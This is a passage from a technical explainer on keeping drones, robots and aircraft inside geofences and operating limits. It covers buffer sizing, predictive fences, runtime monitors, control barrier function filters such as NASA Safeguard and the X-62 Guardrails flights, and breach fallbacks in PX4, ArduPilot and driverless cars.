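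The simplest rule makes the buffer as wide as that height plus half the drone's size. For a drone 1.5 meters across, this is about 84 meters. Operators of multirotors may instead calculate how far the drone travels forward as it falls, ignoring air resistance. A fall from height H takes √(2H/g) seconds, or 4.1 seconds here. At 15 m/s the drone travels 61.7 meters in that time, and adding half its size gives a buffer of about 62 meters.

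A parachute softens the impact but can require a wider buffer because the drone drifts with the wind as it descends. If the parachute opens in one second and the drone then sinks at 5 m/s in an 8 m/s wind, the buffer grows to 148 meters.

Together these strips take up much more land than the flight itself. The narrowest flight geography that EASA considers realistic is three times the drone's size, or 4.5 meters here. Adding 59.5 meters of contingency volume and 62.4 meters of buffer on each side makes the corridor about 248 meters wide on the ground. An operator who controls a fixed piece of land can work inward from its edge instead. A square field 300 meters on a side leaves a flight geography 56 meters across, and a 200-meter field leaves none. The same strips belong around any keep-out zone inside the flight geography, so the drone's planned route must pass the stadium at a distance.

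Winged drones need still more room because they cannot stop in the air. EASA assumes that they turn around, and at 30 m/s with a 30-degree bank the contingency volume is 195.9 meters. They can also keep gliding after the motor is switched off. In EASA's example, a drone that glides 20 meters for each meter of height it loses needs a buffer of almost three kilometers. If the emergency system also sets the control surfaces so that the drone can't glide, the buffer shrinks to 151 meters.

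Even a regulator can easily get this arithmetic wrong. FOCA's example uses the same speed and flight height as EASA's example for a winged drone, but puts the top of the contingency volume at 111 meters instead of 149.5. The difference arises because FOCA uses the reaction and turning heights of a drone flying at 10 m/s instead of 30. This makes its ground buffer about 39 meters too narrow by FOCA's own formula. UK CAA's *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area* asks applicants to explain how they determined each size and to supply data such as turn radius and glide ratio, which gives a reviewer a chance to catch such errors.

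### Fences that act on a predicted position

A contingency volume is a fixed strip sized for the drone's top speed, but a drone moving toward the edge at 1 m/s needs only 1.2 meters before allowances. A predictive fence adjusts the margin to the current speed. At each check, software projects where the machine would come to rest if it began to stop now, and responds if that point is outside the area. This lets slow machines use almost the whole area while keeping a long margin for fast ones.

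The projection can include faults. The Autoware Foundation's *motion velocity boundary departure prevention module*, part of an open-source software package for driverless vehicles, enlarges the vehicle's outline to allow for small position and map errors. It also simulates the vehicle's future path with steering commands altered as if the steering had stuck or responded late, and checks whether that path leaves the boundary. A sidewalk robot driving parallel to a curb has the same problem, because it isn't moving toward the road until a wheel jams.

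Predictive fences can surprise pilots. In the forum thread *False Geofence Trigger*, a user of the PX4 autopilot reported that a quadcopter's recorded track did not appear to reach the fence, yet its breach response had started, as the logs confirmed. The user was accelerating the drone forward to test how it would recover when the pilot let go of the sticks, and suspected that PX4 had predicted a crossing that never happened. The user saw similar behavior in simulation, but nobody in the thread confirmed the cause.

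The stopping formula shows how such an alarm could arise. Suppose the 15 m/s drone is 45 meters from the fence and its pilot has already started to brake. It will stop in 37.5 meters, inside the fence. But if the fence software still adds a full second of reaction time, it will calculate a stopping distance of 52.5 meters and report a breach. A brief hover in response is a nuisance, but the thread also mentions the setting that terminates the flight.

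Another thread, *Geofence Altitude Premature Trigger and Overshoot Loop*, describes an early response that made things worse. The ceiling was 30 meters, but the breach response began at about 24. The drone switched to holding its altitude, but its target altitude was several meters above it, so it climbed toward the ceiling. Any movement of the sticks triggered the response again with a still higher target. The person who reported the problem initially suspected an error in the code for vertical braking distance but later withdrew the suggestion, so the cause remains unclear. The team changed its own software to check the drone's current position instead of the predicted one. The drone now overshoots the ceiling slightly, but the team found this behavior more intuitive and consistent.

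That was a reasonable choice for a drone that climbs slowly over open ground. At 2 m/s, with the same one-second reaction and 3 m/s² braking, it overshoots by 2.7 meters. The delivery drone at 15 m/s would overshoot by 52.5 meters, so at that speed a fence that checks only the current position needs an empty strip behind it.

Every prediction involves a trade-off between false alarms and late reactions, because the estimate of the machine's braking is never exact. Suppose the delivery drone can brake at 6 m/s² when empty but only 3 m/s² with a full load. If the software is set for 3 m/s², an empty drone reacts 18.75 meters earlier than necessary, and if it is set for 6 m/s², a loaded drone crosses the boundary by the same distance. Measuring the load before takeoff would reduce both errors. Otherwise the designer has to choose between them, based on what lies beyond the boundary. Near the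 stadium, an unnecessary stop does far less harm than a late one. Over an empty field, frequent false alarms may be worse, especially if they lead the pilot to switch the fence off.

### When the edge is a condition

A limit on rain needs a margin even though nobody can measure the distance to heavy rain. One JARUS safety objective is that environmental conditions should be "defined, measurable and adhered to." Software can support this through runtime monitoring of the operational design domain (ODD), which compares measured conditions with the domain's limits while the machine works.

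For such limits, the margin has to cover the time the machine needs to detect a change and get to safety. The household robot has a limit of 2 mm of rain per hour, and it must be inside before the rain exceeds that, because braking would leave it in the rain. It is 30 meters from the door and drives at 1 m/s, so it needs 30 seconds to get inside. Its rain sensor takes another 30 seconds to register a change. If rain in that area can intensify by 1 mm per hour within a minute, the robot has to turn back when the sensor reads 1 mm per hour.

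Conditions also change the margin needed at physical boundaries. If wet pavement halves the sidewalk robot's deceleration, its stopping distance rises from 1.2 to 1.95 meters, so a curb margin that is adequate on dry pavement may be too short after rain.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, built a monitor of this kind for a car that parks itself. They started from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian whom the car's object detector missed, and traced its causes back to conditions that a sensor can measure. They then divided each condition into numerical ranges. For example, rain counts as heavy from 0.77 centimeters per hour, and the worst class of fog begins when visibility falls below 60 meters. During operation, a Bayesian network, which models how the probabilities of connected events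 depend on one another, uses the measured values to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly. It also estimates how uncertain that result is, and this kind of output suits gradual limits better than a yes or no.

They also refined the limits with decision trees trained on simulation runs. In the resulting rules, the permitted speed depends on the combination of light, fog and sun angle, which is more realistic than a separate limit for each. But the published rules contradict one another. Under otherwise identical conditions, one rule puts any speed above 43.79 km/h outside the domain, while another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if the rain is light enough. A car driving at 60 km/h in such rain would be both inside and outside the domain. Someone needs to check learned limits for conflicts like this before a machine uses them.

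### A learned component has limits of its own

Many robots and drones perceive their surroundings with a neural network trained on a particular set of images. Those images may not cover the same conditions as the whole system's ODD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The system's ODD allowed only certain distances, angles and attitudes on approach. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in the training set, about 64 percent, met those limits, and the researchers removed the rest before training.

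A mismatch in the other direction is more dangerous. The household robot's ODD might allow work at 50 lux and in light rain, while its network was trained only on dry lawns at noon. At dusk in a drizzle, every reading would be within limits, but the conditions would be unlike those in the network's training data. An ODD monitor can't detect this from the readings alone.

An ODD monitor may also be unable to check every limit in the ODD. The runway system's ODD required clear daylight and no fog, but the image data included no weather information, so the monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude. When the researchers added artificial fog, blur and noise to the test images, the monitor could not detect the change because the position and attitude stayed the same.

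They therefore added two other checks. An out-of-distribution monitor compares each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixels are) and quantity of edges with the values in the training images, and flags the image if any of the four is extreme. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the network's internal values for patterns unlike those that accompanied correct detections. This can catch errors on images that look ordinary, but only after the network has produced its answer.

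With these monitors too, reducing false alarms delays the reaction. If each of the four image checks excluded the most extreme 1 percent of ordinary images, up to 4 percent of ordinary images would raise an alarm. At ten images per second, that could mean a false alarm every two and a half seconds. A designer can require five suspicious images in a row before the machine reacts, but this adds about half a second to the reaction time. The drone at 15 m/s would then need another 7.5 meters of margin.

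## How can software hold a moving machine inside its boundary?

A margin works only if something makes the machine react when it gets there, and the main controller may fail to do so. That controller could be a neural network too complex to check, such as a language model, a commercial autopilot with an undiscovered fault, or a person with a joystick. Runtime assurance adds a second, much simpler program between the main controller and the motors. This monitor checks every command while the machine runs, and replaces or changes any that would take the machine outside its limits. Engineers have to verify the monitor thoroughly, but they don't have to verify it again each time someone updates the main controller.

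*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

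### Switching to a backup

The Simplex architecture, the older form of runtime assurance, pairs the main controller with a backup that does one simple thing reliably, such as braking to a hover. At each step, a monitor predicts the machine's next state under the main controller's command. In *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), the monitor passes the command on unchanged if that state is safe and otherwise sends the backup's command.

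The delivery drone that flies at 15 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 37.5 meters to stop. Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second and the backup responds at once. With 40 meters left before the fence, one more step at full speed would leave 38.5 meters, so the monitor lets the drone continue. At 38.5 meters, another step would leave only 37, so the backup takes over and stops the drone one meter from the fence.

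The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. An unlatched design returns it as soon as the danger condition clears. If the main controller is still steering across the fence, the two controllers may alternate many times a second, which wears out motors and makes the motion jerky. A latched design keeps the backup in control until the machine meets a separate release condition. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its maneuver until the jet's path is clear of the ground.

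Operators may switch off a monitor that interrupts too often. Hobbs and colleagues report that the developers of Auto GCAS, a system that automatically steers aircraft away from the ground, ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the developers decided that a rescue would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot indicated that a single false rescue would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

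### Safeguard, a separate box with its own receiver

NASA applied the Simplex idea to geofencing in the second half of the 2010s with a system called Safeguard. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues explain in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* why it had to be separate from the autopilot. On commercial drones, the geofence usually shared its sensors, processor and operating system with the autopilot, so one fault could disable both. Safeguard had its own satellite receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter, and the team designed it to fit almost any small or midsize drone.

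Safeguard drew three boundaries around each limit:

- **Hard boundary.** This is the limit itself, which the drone must never cross.
- **Terminate boundary.** It lies a distance ε inside the hard boundary, where ε is the farthest the drone could travel after losing motor power. When the drone reaches it, Safeguard sends a signal that can cut the power.
- **Warning boundary.** It lies farther in, at ρε, where the operator chooses a factor ρ greater than one. A signal here gives the pilot or autopilot a chance to turn back.

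Both distances change with the drone's motion. A drone that loses power at 15 m/s and a height of 60 meters falls for 3.5 seconds and travels about 52 meters horizontally, ignoring air resistance. With ρ = 1.5, the warning comes about 79 meters from the hard boundary.

The team proved many of Safeguard's basic functions correct, including the one that checks whether a ray crosses a polygon edge. The proofs do not cover rounding errors, so the team also compared the code with its specification on 500 polygons, with 200 points each, and checked that any disagreements occurred only very close to an edge.

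*Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes 48 flights, two of which ended when Safeguard actually cut the motor power. In one, the drone flew toward the boundary as planned and fell into a net. In the other, the drone was meant to fly toward the boundary under program control, but it surged upward when the operator switched to automatic flight. It then began an emergency landing without holding its position, and drifted toward the boundary in the wind. The safety pilot tried to regain control, but Safeguard fired a wire cutter first, and the drone came down inside the boundary.

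The two drones fell 6.14 and 3.10 meters farther forward than a simple ballistic calculation predicts. Wind and the lift from propellers that are still slowing down can carry a drone forward, so a calculation that ignores the air can underestimate how far it will travel. Safeguard allowed for this by assuming some extra acceleration just before the fall, but the team would have had to double the horizontal acceleration to match where the first drone landed.

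Safeguard also signaled termination if either of its two satellite position sources failed or if they diverged too far. This avoids relying on a bad position, but a receiver fault alone can then bring down an otherwise working drone. Dill and colleagues therefore suggest reserving a simple power cut for places where a crash is acceptable, such as over an uninhabited field.

### A number that must stay above zero

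Newer safety filters adjust a command gradually instead of blocking it outright. Many use a control barrier function, a formula h based on the machine's state that is positive where the machine is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows only commands that keep h from falling below zero.

For a drone approaching a fence, a natural choice is the distance left minus the distance it needs to stop:

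h = d − v²/(2a),

where d is the distance to the fence, v is the speed toward it and a is the strongest available braking. If the drone is moving away, v counts as zero. With 40 meters left at 15 m/s and 3 m/s² of braking, h = 40 − 37.5 = 2.5 meters. The drone has 2.5 meters to spare before it must brake as hard as it can.

To see how a command affects h, let u be the commanded acceleration toward the fence, so that braking makes u negative. The distance shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at rate u. Therefore h changes at the rate

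dh/dt = −v − vu/a.

At a steady 15 m/s, h falls by 15 meters per second and would reach zero in a sixth of a second. With full braking, u = −3, the two terms cancel and h stays constant, because the distance left and the distance needed to stop shrink at the same rate.

The filter could wait until h reached zero and then order full braking, but this would be as abrupt as a switch. Instead it limits how fast h may fall:

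dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The constant α sets how boldly the drone may approach. If h starts at 2.5 meters and α is 1 per second, h is still at least 0.92 meters after one second and at least 0.34 after two. It keeps shrinking but never becomes negative. Substituting the rate of change and solving for u gives the largest acceleration the filter permits:

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

For the drone at 15 m/s with α = 1:

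| Distance left (m) | h (m) | Largest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 22.5 | +1.5 |
| 52.5 | 15 | 0 |
| 45 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| 40 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 37.5 | 0 | −3 |
| 35 | −2.5 | −3.5 (impossible) |

At 60 meters from the boundary, the drone may still speed up a little. At 52.5 meters, which is also the margin for a one-second reaction time, it must begin to slow down. At 37.5 meters it must brake fully.

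In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) write the filter as an optimization problem. The software picks the command closest to what the pilot or main controller requested, from those that the machine can carry out and that satisfy the inequality. Suppose that at 40 meters the pilot asks for an acceleration of 2 m/s² toward the fence and 1 m/s² along it. The filter changes the acceleration toward the fence to −2.5 m/s² and leaves the acceleration along it unchanged.

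The speed term makes the rate of change of h depend on the commanded acceleration, which the filter can adjust. If h were only the distance to the fence, its rate of change would depend on the current speed and not on the command. Designers who start from distance alone have to differentiate twice before the acceleration appears, and they also have to limit the approach speed.

### The permitted area is not the safe set

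A drone flying at 15 m/s toward a fence 35 meters away is still inside the permitted area, but even with full braking it will stop 2.5 meters past the fence. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid it. The safe set contains only the states from which the machine can still stay inside the boundary, so it depends on speed, heading and how hard the machine can brake or turn, as well as position.

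The stopping formula describes this set exactly for a drone that brakes in a straight line. For a winged aircraft, which has to roll, turn and keep flying, there is usually no such formula, and computing the full set becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. The backup-set method avoids this by testing one state at a time:

1. Choose a backup maneuver, such as braking to a hover or turning around.
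2. Choose a small backup set of states in which the machine can safely remain, such as hovering almost motionless inside the fence.
3. Simulate the maneuver from the machine's current state for a fixed time T.
4. Record the smallest value of the boundary function during the simulation, and check whether the machine ends in the backup set.

In symbols,

h<sub>I</sub>(x) = min{ h<sub>b</sub>(state after T), smallest h between now and T },

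where x is the current state, h measures the room left before the boundary and h<sub>b</sub> is positive inside the backup set. If h<sub>I</sub> is at least zero, the machine has a known way to stay inside. It doesn't have to use it yet.

Whether a position is safe can depend on the drone's heading. Suppose a winged drone flies at 30 m/s and its backup maneuver is a half circle at a 30-degree bank. The radius of the turn is v²/(g tan 30°), or about 159 meters. If the drone is heading straight for a fence 200 meters away, the turn leaves 41 meters to spare, ignoring the time it takes to roll. If it starts the turn 150 meters away, it crosses the fence by 9 meters. But a drone flying parallel to the fence at 150 meters can turn away without getting any closer.

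The method is cautious, because a different maneuver might save the drone when this one can't. Like the temporal-logic checks, it can also miss an excursion between two sampled points, unless the points are close together or the software adds a buffer.

Singletary and colleagues used the method on a racing drone with a seven-inch frame. Solving the optimization problem with a simulated maneuver usually requires a desktop-grade processor, so they blended the pilot's command with the backup command. The backup has nearly all the control at the boundary, so a maneuver that only stopped the drone would have left the pilot stuck there. Their maneuver also moved the drone away from the boundary. The filter ran 400 times a second on a ten-gram microcontroller.

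In one test, the pilot flew the drone at a virtual wall at 104 km/h and kept commanding it forward. The drone began to brake 15 meters from the wall and stopped 1.7 meters short of it. Its average deceleration was about 31 m/s², roughly ten times what the delivery drone manages. In another test, the pilot stopped sending commands at a height of 70 meters to imitate a lost radio link. The drone fell until it reached 60 km/h, and the filter brought it to a stop 1.8 meters above the ground.

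### An F-16 flown at a geofence on purpose

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to a full-size jet. Their software, called Guardrails, flew on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing experimental flight controls, at Edwards Air Force Base in California between September 9 and 20, 2024. The team says no one had previously reported using control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

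Guardrails calculates h<sub>I</sub> by simulating a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, to the left or right, whichever is shorter. It then mixes two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e<sup>−βh<sub>I</sub></sup>.

If h<sub>I</sub> is zero or less, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. Far from the limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot hardly notices the software. The constant β sets how quickly control shifts. If β were 0.1 per meter, the backup's share would be under 1 percent with 50 meters to spare, 37 percent with 10 meters and 100 percent with none. For the geofence, the team converted distance into a measure of time to collision, so that the software would respond earlier to a faster approach.

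The team ran fourteen test scenarios over five flights, with a human pilot deliberately trying to break the limits:

- **Load factor.** The pilot pulled hard on the stick, asking for far more than the limit of 4 g. The command from Guardrails stayed within the limit, but the measured force exceeded it by fractions of a g.
- **Altitude.** The pilot tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor at 18,700. The jet stayed between them, although it bobbed up and down near the limit as the pilot kept pushing.
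- **Geofence.** The jet flew straight at the fence. After about 25 seconds, the commands from Guardrails began to differ sharply from the pilot's, and the jet banked until it flew parallel to the fence. For roughly the next 25 seconds the pilot commanded aggressive rolls toward the forbidden side. With λ close to 1, Guardrails overrode nearly all of this and the jet stayed parallel.
- **Combined limits.** In one test the pilot flew away from the fence, got control back, then turned hard toward it again with the nose down. Guardrails turned the jet along the fence as it reached the altitude floor, and let the pilot pull up, but only to 4 g. In another, the pilot attacked the limits several times over ten minutes.

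The jet never crossed the geofence or an altitude limit. The small overshoots in load factor are little evidence for or against the barrier method, because Guardrails handled that limit by capping the command. The real jet's response didn't exactly match the simple lag in the team's model. A lower cap or a better model of the response would have prevented the overshoots.

The team acknowledges several shortcomings in Guardrails. It began to act rather far from the altitude floor, which took away room the pilot could have used safely. A stronger backup or a sharper transition would reduce the bobbing, but the sharper transition would leave the pilot less control near the limit. The turn at the geofence could also begin more gradually. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly, and Guardrails neither controlled speed nor imposed the limits on pitch angle and angle of attack that might have prevented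 the loss. The most fundamental shortcoming is that the assurances depend on the model, which treats the jet as a point, assumes it flies exactly where its nose points, and leaves out wind. The team defends such simplified models by citing successful work on drones and legged robots.

### From a test range to a back yard

The F-16 flights show that the calculation can run on a real aircraft with complicated dynamics and withstand an operator trying to defeat it. That is better evidence than simulation alone. But a pilot was aboard throughout and took over to end one of the tests.

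Other safeguards around this kind of experiment remove many of the hardest cases. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a proposed flight test of a neural network supervised by collision and geofence filters, on either the X-62 or a Learjet. A safety pilot could take control at any time, and separate safety trips would disconnect the experimental software if the aircraft left a limited part of its flight envelope. The aircraft would fly only by day, in clear weather, at altitudes that ruled out hitting the ground, and with no traffic nearby except the aircraft in the test.

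A delivery drone has nobody aboard, and the same disturbances affect it much more than they affect a jet. A 10 m/s wind is 5 percent of the speed of a jet flying at 200 m/s, but two-thirds of the speed of a drone flying at 15 m/s. A five-meter position error is trivial over a test range, but it is more than half the depth of the patient's yard. The racing drone is more relevant evidence because it was small, had no one aboard and stopped within meters of its limit. But its builders fitted the thrust model to that drone's own flight data. A delivery drone's weight changes with each parcel, so its model would have to change too.

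### When the assumptions fail

Suppose wind pushes the drone toward the fence at half a meter per second and the model leaves this out. If the filter runs ten times a second, each prediction of h can be five centimeters too high. *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026) makes the general point that a bounded prediction error weakens the guarantee by a bounded amount. The amount is easy to work out for a filter that lets h fall by at most 10 percent per step. In the worst case

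next h = 0.9 × current h − 0.05,

which settles at −0.5 meters. The designer can compensate by moving the software's fence half a meter inward, but has to know the largest possible error to do so. An unexpectedly strong gust or heavy parcel would invalidate the calculation.

A different failure occurs when the drone cannot accelerate hard enough. At 35 meters in the table above, the filter requires 3.5 m/s² of braking but the drone can produce only 3, so no command satisfies both the barrier and the motor limits. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) proves that a quadrotor will keep its distance from obstacles if it starts far enough away, it is not approaching too fast, and the optimization problem always has a solution. With too little acceleration available, the problem can have no solution, especially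 when the drone is fast or meets several obstacles at once. The software then needs another rule, such as choosing the command that violates the limit least, and the proof no longer applies.

Rahmadiansah's simulations also show that a filter leaves very little margin when everything works. Without the filter, the drone came about 1.4 to 1.6 meters closer to obstacles than the required clearance allowed. The filter kept the drone at the required clearance, but with at most a millimeter to spare. A filter that interferes as little as possible lets the drone use all the space inside the boundary, so any allowance for error has to be built into the boundary beforehand.

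Rahmadiansah assumes that the filter knows the drone's true position. If the delivery drone's receiver reports 40 meters to the fence but may be off by 3 meters, the true distance could be 37 meters, which would make h −0.5 instead of 2.5. The filter should therefore calculate h from the position closest to the fence that the receiver's error allows.

A barrier function may not be enough, even when it accounts for the worst-case position error. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated city traffic of about 65 drones modeled on the Amazon MK30. A learned policy controlled the drones' speeds, and position errors of up to 60 meters along each axis made dangerous encounters look safe. The researchers tried two remedies based on the same worst-case estimate. Correcting the policy's commands with a barrier function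 barely helped. Giving the policy the worst-case positions and leaving its commands uncorrected cut near collisions by 90 percent. The drones were avoiding each other, not a fence, and could control only their speed, so the result may not carry over to geofencing. Still, it is a reason to test the filter, controller and sensors together instead of relying on the barrier formula.

The backup maneuver must also remain possible. A turn requires airspeed, working controls and clear air to turn into. Guardrails assumes that the jet is upright when the turn begins, and Auto GCAS will not start a rescue if the jet is too slow or a system it depends on has failed. When an Amazon drone lost a propeller to a cable in Huntington Woods, its normal braking was no longer reliable. A filter that still simulated an intact drone would have kept calculating that the drone had more than enough room to stop.

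The standard method requires that the machine be able to remain in its backup set indefinitely, but a hovering drone can't, because its battery runs down. The proof still holds mathematically if the model leaves out the battery. Hobbs and colleagues include remaining fuel among the variables in a spacecraft example, and a drone's designer could do the same with charge. The backup maneuver would then have to end on the ground, at a place inside the boundary where the drone is able and permitted to land.

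## What should the machine do when it reaches the edge?

A drone carrying a parcel that stops and hovers at the edge of its operating area is still inside it, but its battery is draining. Its next action should depend largely on what still works. Flying home requires a reliable position and enough charge, and consulting a person requires a radio link. Landing requires clear ground, so it may be the best fallback over an empty park but the worst over a road.

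### Eight fallbacks

The mildest fallback is to warn the pilot or operator, which is enough if someone is watching and has time to act. But if a drone is flying toward a stadium at 15 m/s, a warning 50 meters away comes too late for a pilot who needs five seconds to react.

Holding position suits problems likely to pass quickly, such as a brief loss of satellite signal or a person standing in a doorway. Holding becomes dangerous when the machine is in the way or when waiting uses up the energy it needs to leave. In July 2026, driverless taxis idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

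A machine can also go back the way it came. If rain catches the household robot halfway across the lawn, the ground behind it is most likely to be passable, because the robot has just crossed it. Turning back fails if someone has since shut the door or if there is no room to turn, which is a particular problem for winged drones.

A drone that returns home in a straight line may follow a path it has never flown. Suppose the keep-out zone around the stadium has a radius of 300 meters, and its center is 100 meters to one side of the straight line between the pharmacy and the patient's house. The outbound route goes around the zone, but a direct return would cross 566 meters of it, which takes about 38 seconds at 15 m/s. The drone should return home only if software has checked the return path against the same fences as the outbound one and the battery has enough charge. A 5 m/s tailwind on the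 way out becomes a headwind on the way back, cutting ground speed from 20 m/s to 10, so the return takes twice as long over the same distance.

Landing is the right choice when the drone might not be able to stay in the air and the ground below is clear. It may be the most dangerous choice over a highway or a crowd. Landing can also prolong a breach. If a gust pushes the drone over a neighbor's lawn and it lands there, a breach that would have lasted a few seconds continues until someone collects the drone.

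A ground robot can usually move to a safer stopping place, such as the building side of a sidewalk, provided it can still sense its surroundings and steer. If its cameras have failed, driving two meters to get out of people's way could be riskier than staying where it is.

Requesting help from a remote operator works when the machine can wait safely and the operator can answer from the camera images. It fails when the link is down or too many machines send requests at once.

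The last resort is to end the flight by cutting the power. This makes sense only if the drone is out of control and the ground beneath it is emptier than the ground ahead. A falling drone keeps moving forward, so the software has to account for where it will land, not just what is directly below.

### What PX4 and ArduPilot offer

When a drone breaches its fence, the PX4 autopilot can issue a warning, but more commonly it returns the drone to a safe location at once. The fence applies in every flight mode, including manual. PX4 rejects a newly uploaded fence if a drone in flight would immediately breach it. This protects against a badly drawn fence, but it also means an operator can't use a fence to tell a drone that the airspace around it has just closed.

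ArduPilot has four settings for airplanes: only report the breach, return to the launch point, fly to a designated return point, or fly to that point while the pilot controls the throttle. The return point is the geometric center of the breached fence unless the operator has set up rally points, which are alternative places to land or hold.

That center can be outside the fence. The patient's yard wraps around the greenhouse, and its center of area, at about (6.6, 3.8), falls on the greenhouse. An airplane with a larger fence of the same shape would respond to a breach by flying to a point outside the fence. The operator can avoid this by loading a rally point inside the fence and setting the autopilot to use it.

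While ArduPilot carries out a return action, it records further breaches but doesn't respond to them. This is because an airplane returning to land has to descend through any minimum-altitude fence, and a second response would interrupt the landing. But the airplane will also fly through a keep-out zone around a stadium if the zone is on its way home.

By default, the pilot can't change the flight mode until the airplane is back inside the fence. The autopilot also ignores small stick corrections that it would otherwise accept in automatic modes. These restrictions keep the inputs that caused the breach from spoiling the recovery, but they also prevent a pilot who can see that the automatic route is bad from correcting it. An operator can turn off the lock on mode changes, and whether to do so depends on whether the pilot or the autopilot is more likely to be wrong. The lock probably helps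 a beginner but may not help an experienced pilot flying near a stadium.

### When several things go wrong together

A single breach action can't cover a drone that is outside its fence with a failing battery and no radio link. *DesCert* describes a separate monitor for a multirotor running ArduPilot, with a response to each of several problems. In order of priority, they are:

| Problem | First response | If that is not enough |
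|---|---|---|
| Battery low | Return to the launch point | Below a second threshold, land at once and report the location |
| No satellite fix for 3 seconds | Hover for 5 seconds | Go to the last completed waypoint on inertial sensors, land and report |
| Breach of the height, range or polygon limit | Try to regain the margin within 5 seconds | Land, report and end the mission |
| No signal from the ground station for 3 seconds | Go to a rally point and try to reconnect for 5 seconds | Return to the launch point and end the mission |

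The battery comes first because every other response uses it, and the radio link comes last because the drone can fly without it. If the link comes back, the drone resumes its mission, but the monitor counts the interruptions, and the drone goes home after the third. This order is based on a ranking of six objectives, in which staying inside the fence for the safety of people and property is first, avoiding a crash is second, and completing the mission is fifth.

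After losing its satellite fix, the drone heads for the last waypoint instead of a rally point because it had good reception there. It relies on inertial sensors to fly back, so its position error grows quickly. A constant error of b in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.05 m/s², the error is 10 meters after 20 seconds, which is how long the drone takes to reach a waypoint 300 meters back at 15 m/s, and 90 meters after a minute. Returning to the last waypoint is sensible when waypoints are close together, but over a long delivery leg the drone might do better to land sooner.

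The five-second limit on recovering from a breach also keeps a drone that can't overcome the wind from drifting much farther out. At a net drift of 3 m/s, the drone moves another 15 meters out in five seconds and 90 meters in thirty. But landing when the limit expires may put the drone down outside the fence. *DesCert*'s example mission used only keep-in fences. For a keep-out zone over a crowd, the second step should be to leave by the shortest route and then land.

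The return routes also need more checking. *DesCert* assumes that every point along the planned route is inside the fence, but it requires only that the rally points themselves be inside, not the routes to them. If the operating area is L-shaped, a drone at the end of one arm could fly straight toward a rally point in the other arm and leave the area on the way.

### Minimal risk maneuvers

A driverless car reaches a minimal risk condition through a minimal risk maneuver. ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), sets minimum requirements for two types. In a straight stop, the car brakes without following the lane, and in an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay in its lane. The classification also includes stopping on the shoulder, and it allows the car to switch types partway through.

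The standard says that a minimal risk maneuver should stop the car "in the safest achievable way", which is not necessarily the quickest. The car may break traffic rules if that reduces the risk, for example by stopping in a lane. Once the maneuver begins, the automated system cannot return to normal driving on its own. A temporary pause within the operational design domain (ODD), such as waiting for conditions to improve, does not count as a minimal risk maneuver. The standard does not say how a system should decide to start the maneuver, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes.

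Stopping may not be safe enough, even when a car does it correctly. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes earlier simulations by several of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions, this fallback could be considered unsafe. They argue that a maneuver must take the surroundings into account to qualify as minimizing risk.

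*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for hierarchies of minimal risk conditions, because systems can degrade in many ways. A sidewalk robot that has lost only its radio link, for example, could drive back to its depot. If it had lost its map position but its cameras still worked, it could pull over to the wall. If the cameras failed too, it could only stop and switch on its lights. Requiring a return to the depot in every case would demand something a damaged robot can't do, and accepting an immediate stop in every case would let a robot that mostly works block the sidewalk.

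A hierarchy should still distinguish attainable conditions from expected ones, as the Stanford proposal does. The machine should reach the best condition its remaining abilities allow, but some conditions should count as failures even when nothing better was possible.

### "When in doubt, stop" during a power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the street. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director later testified that the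 cars had few problems early in the blackout but more as the blackout continued into the evening.

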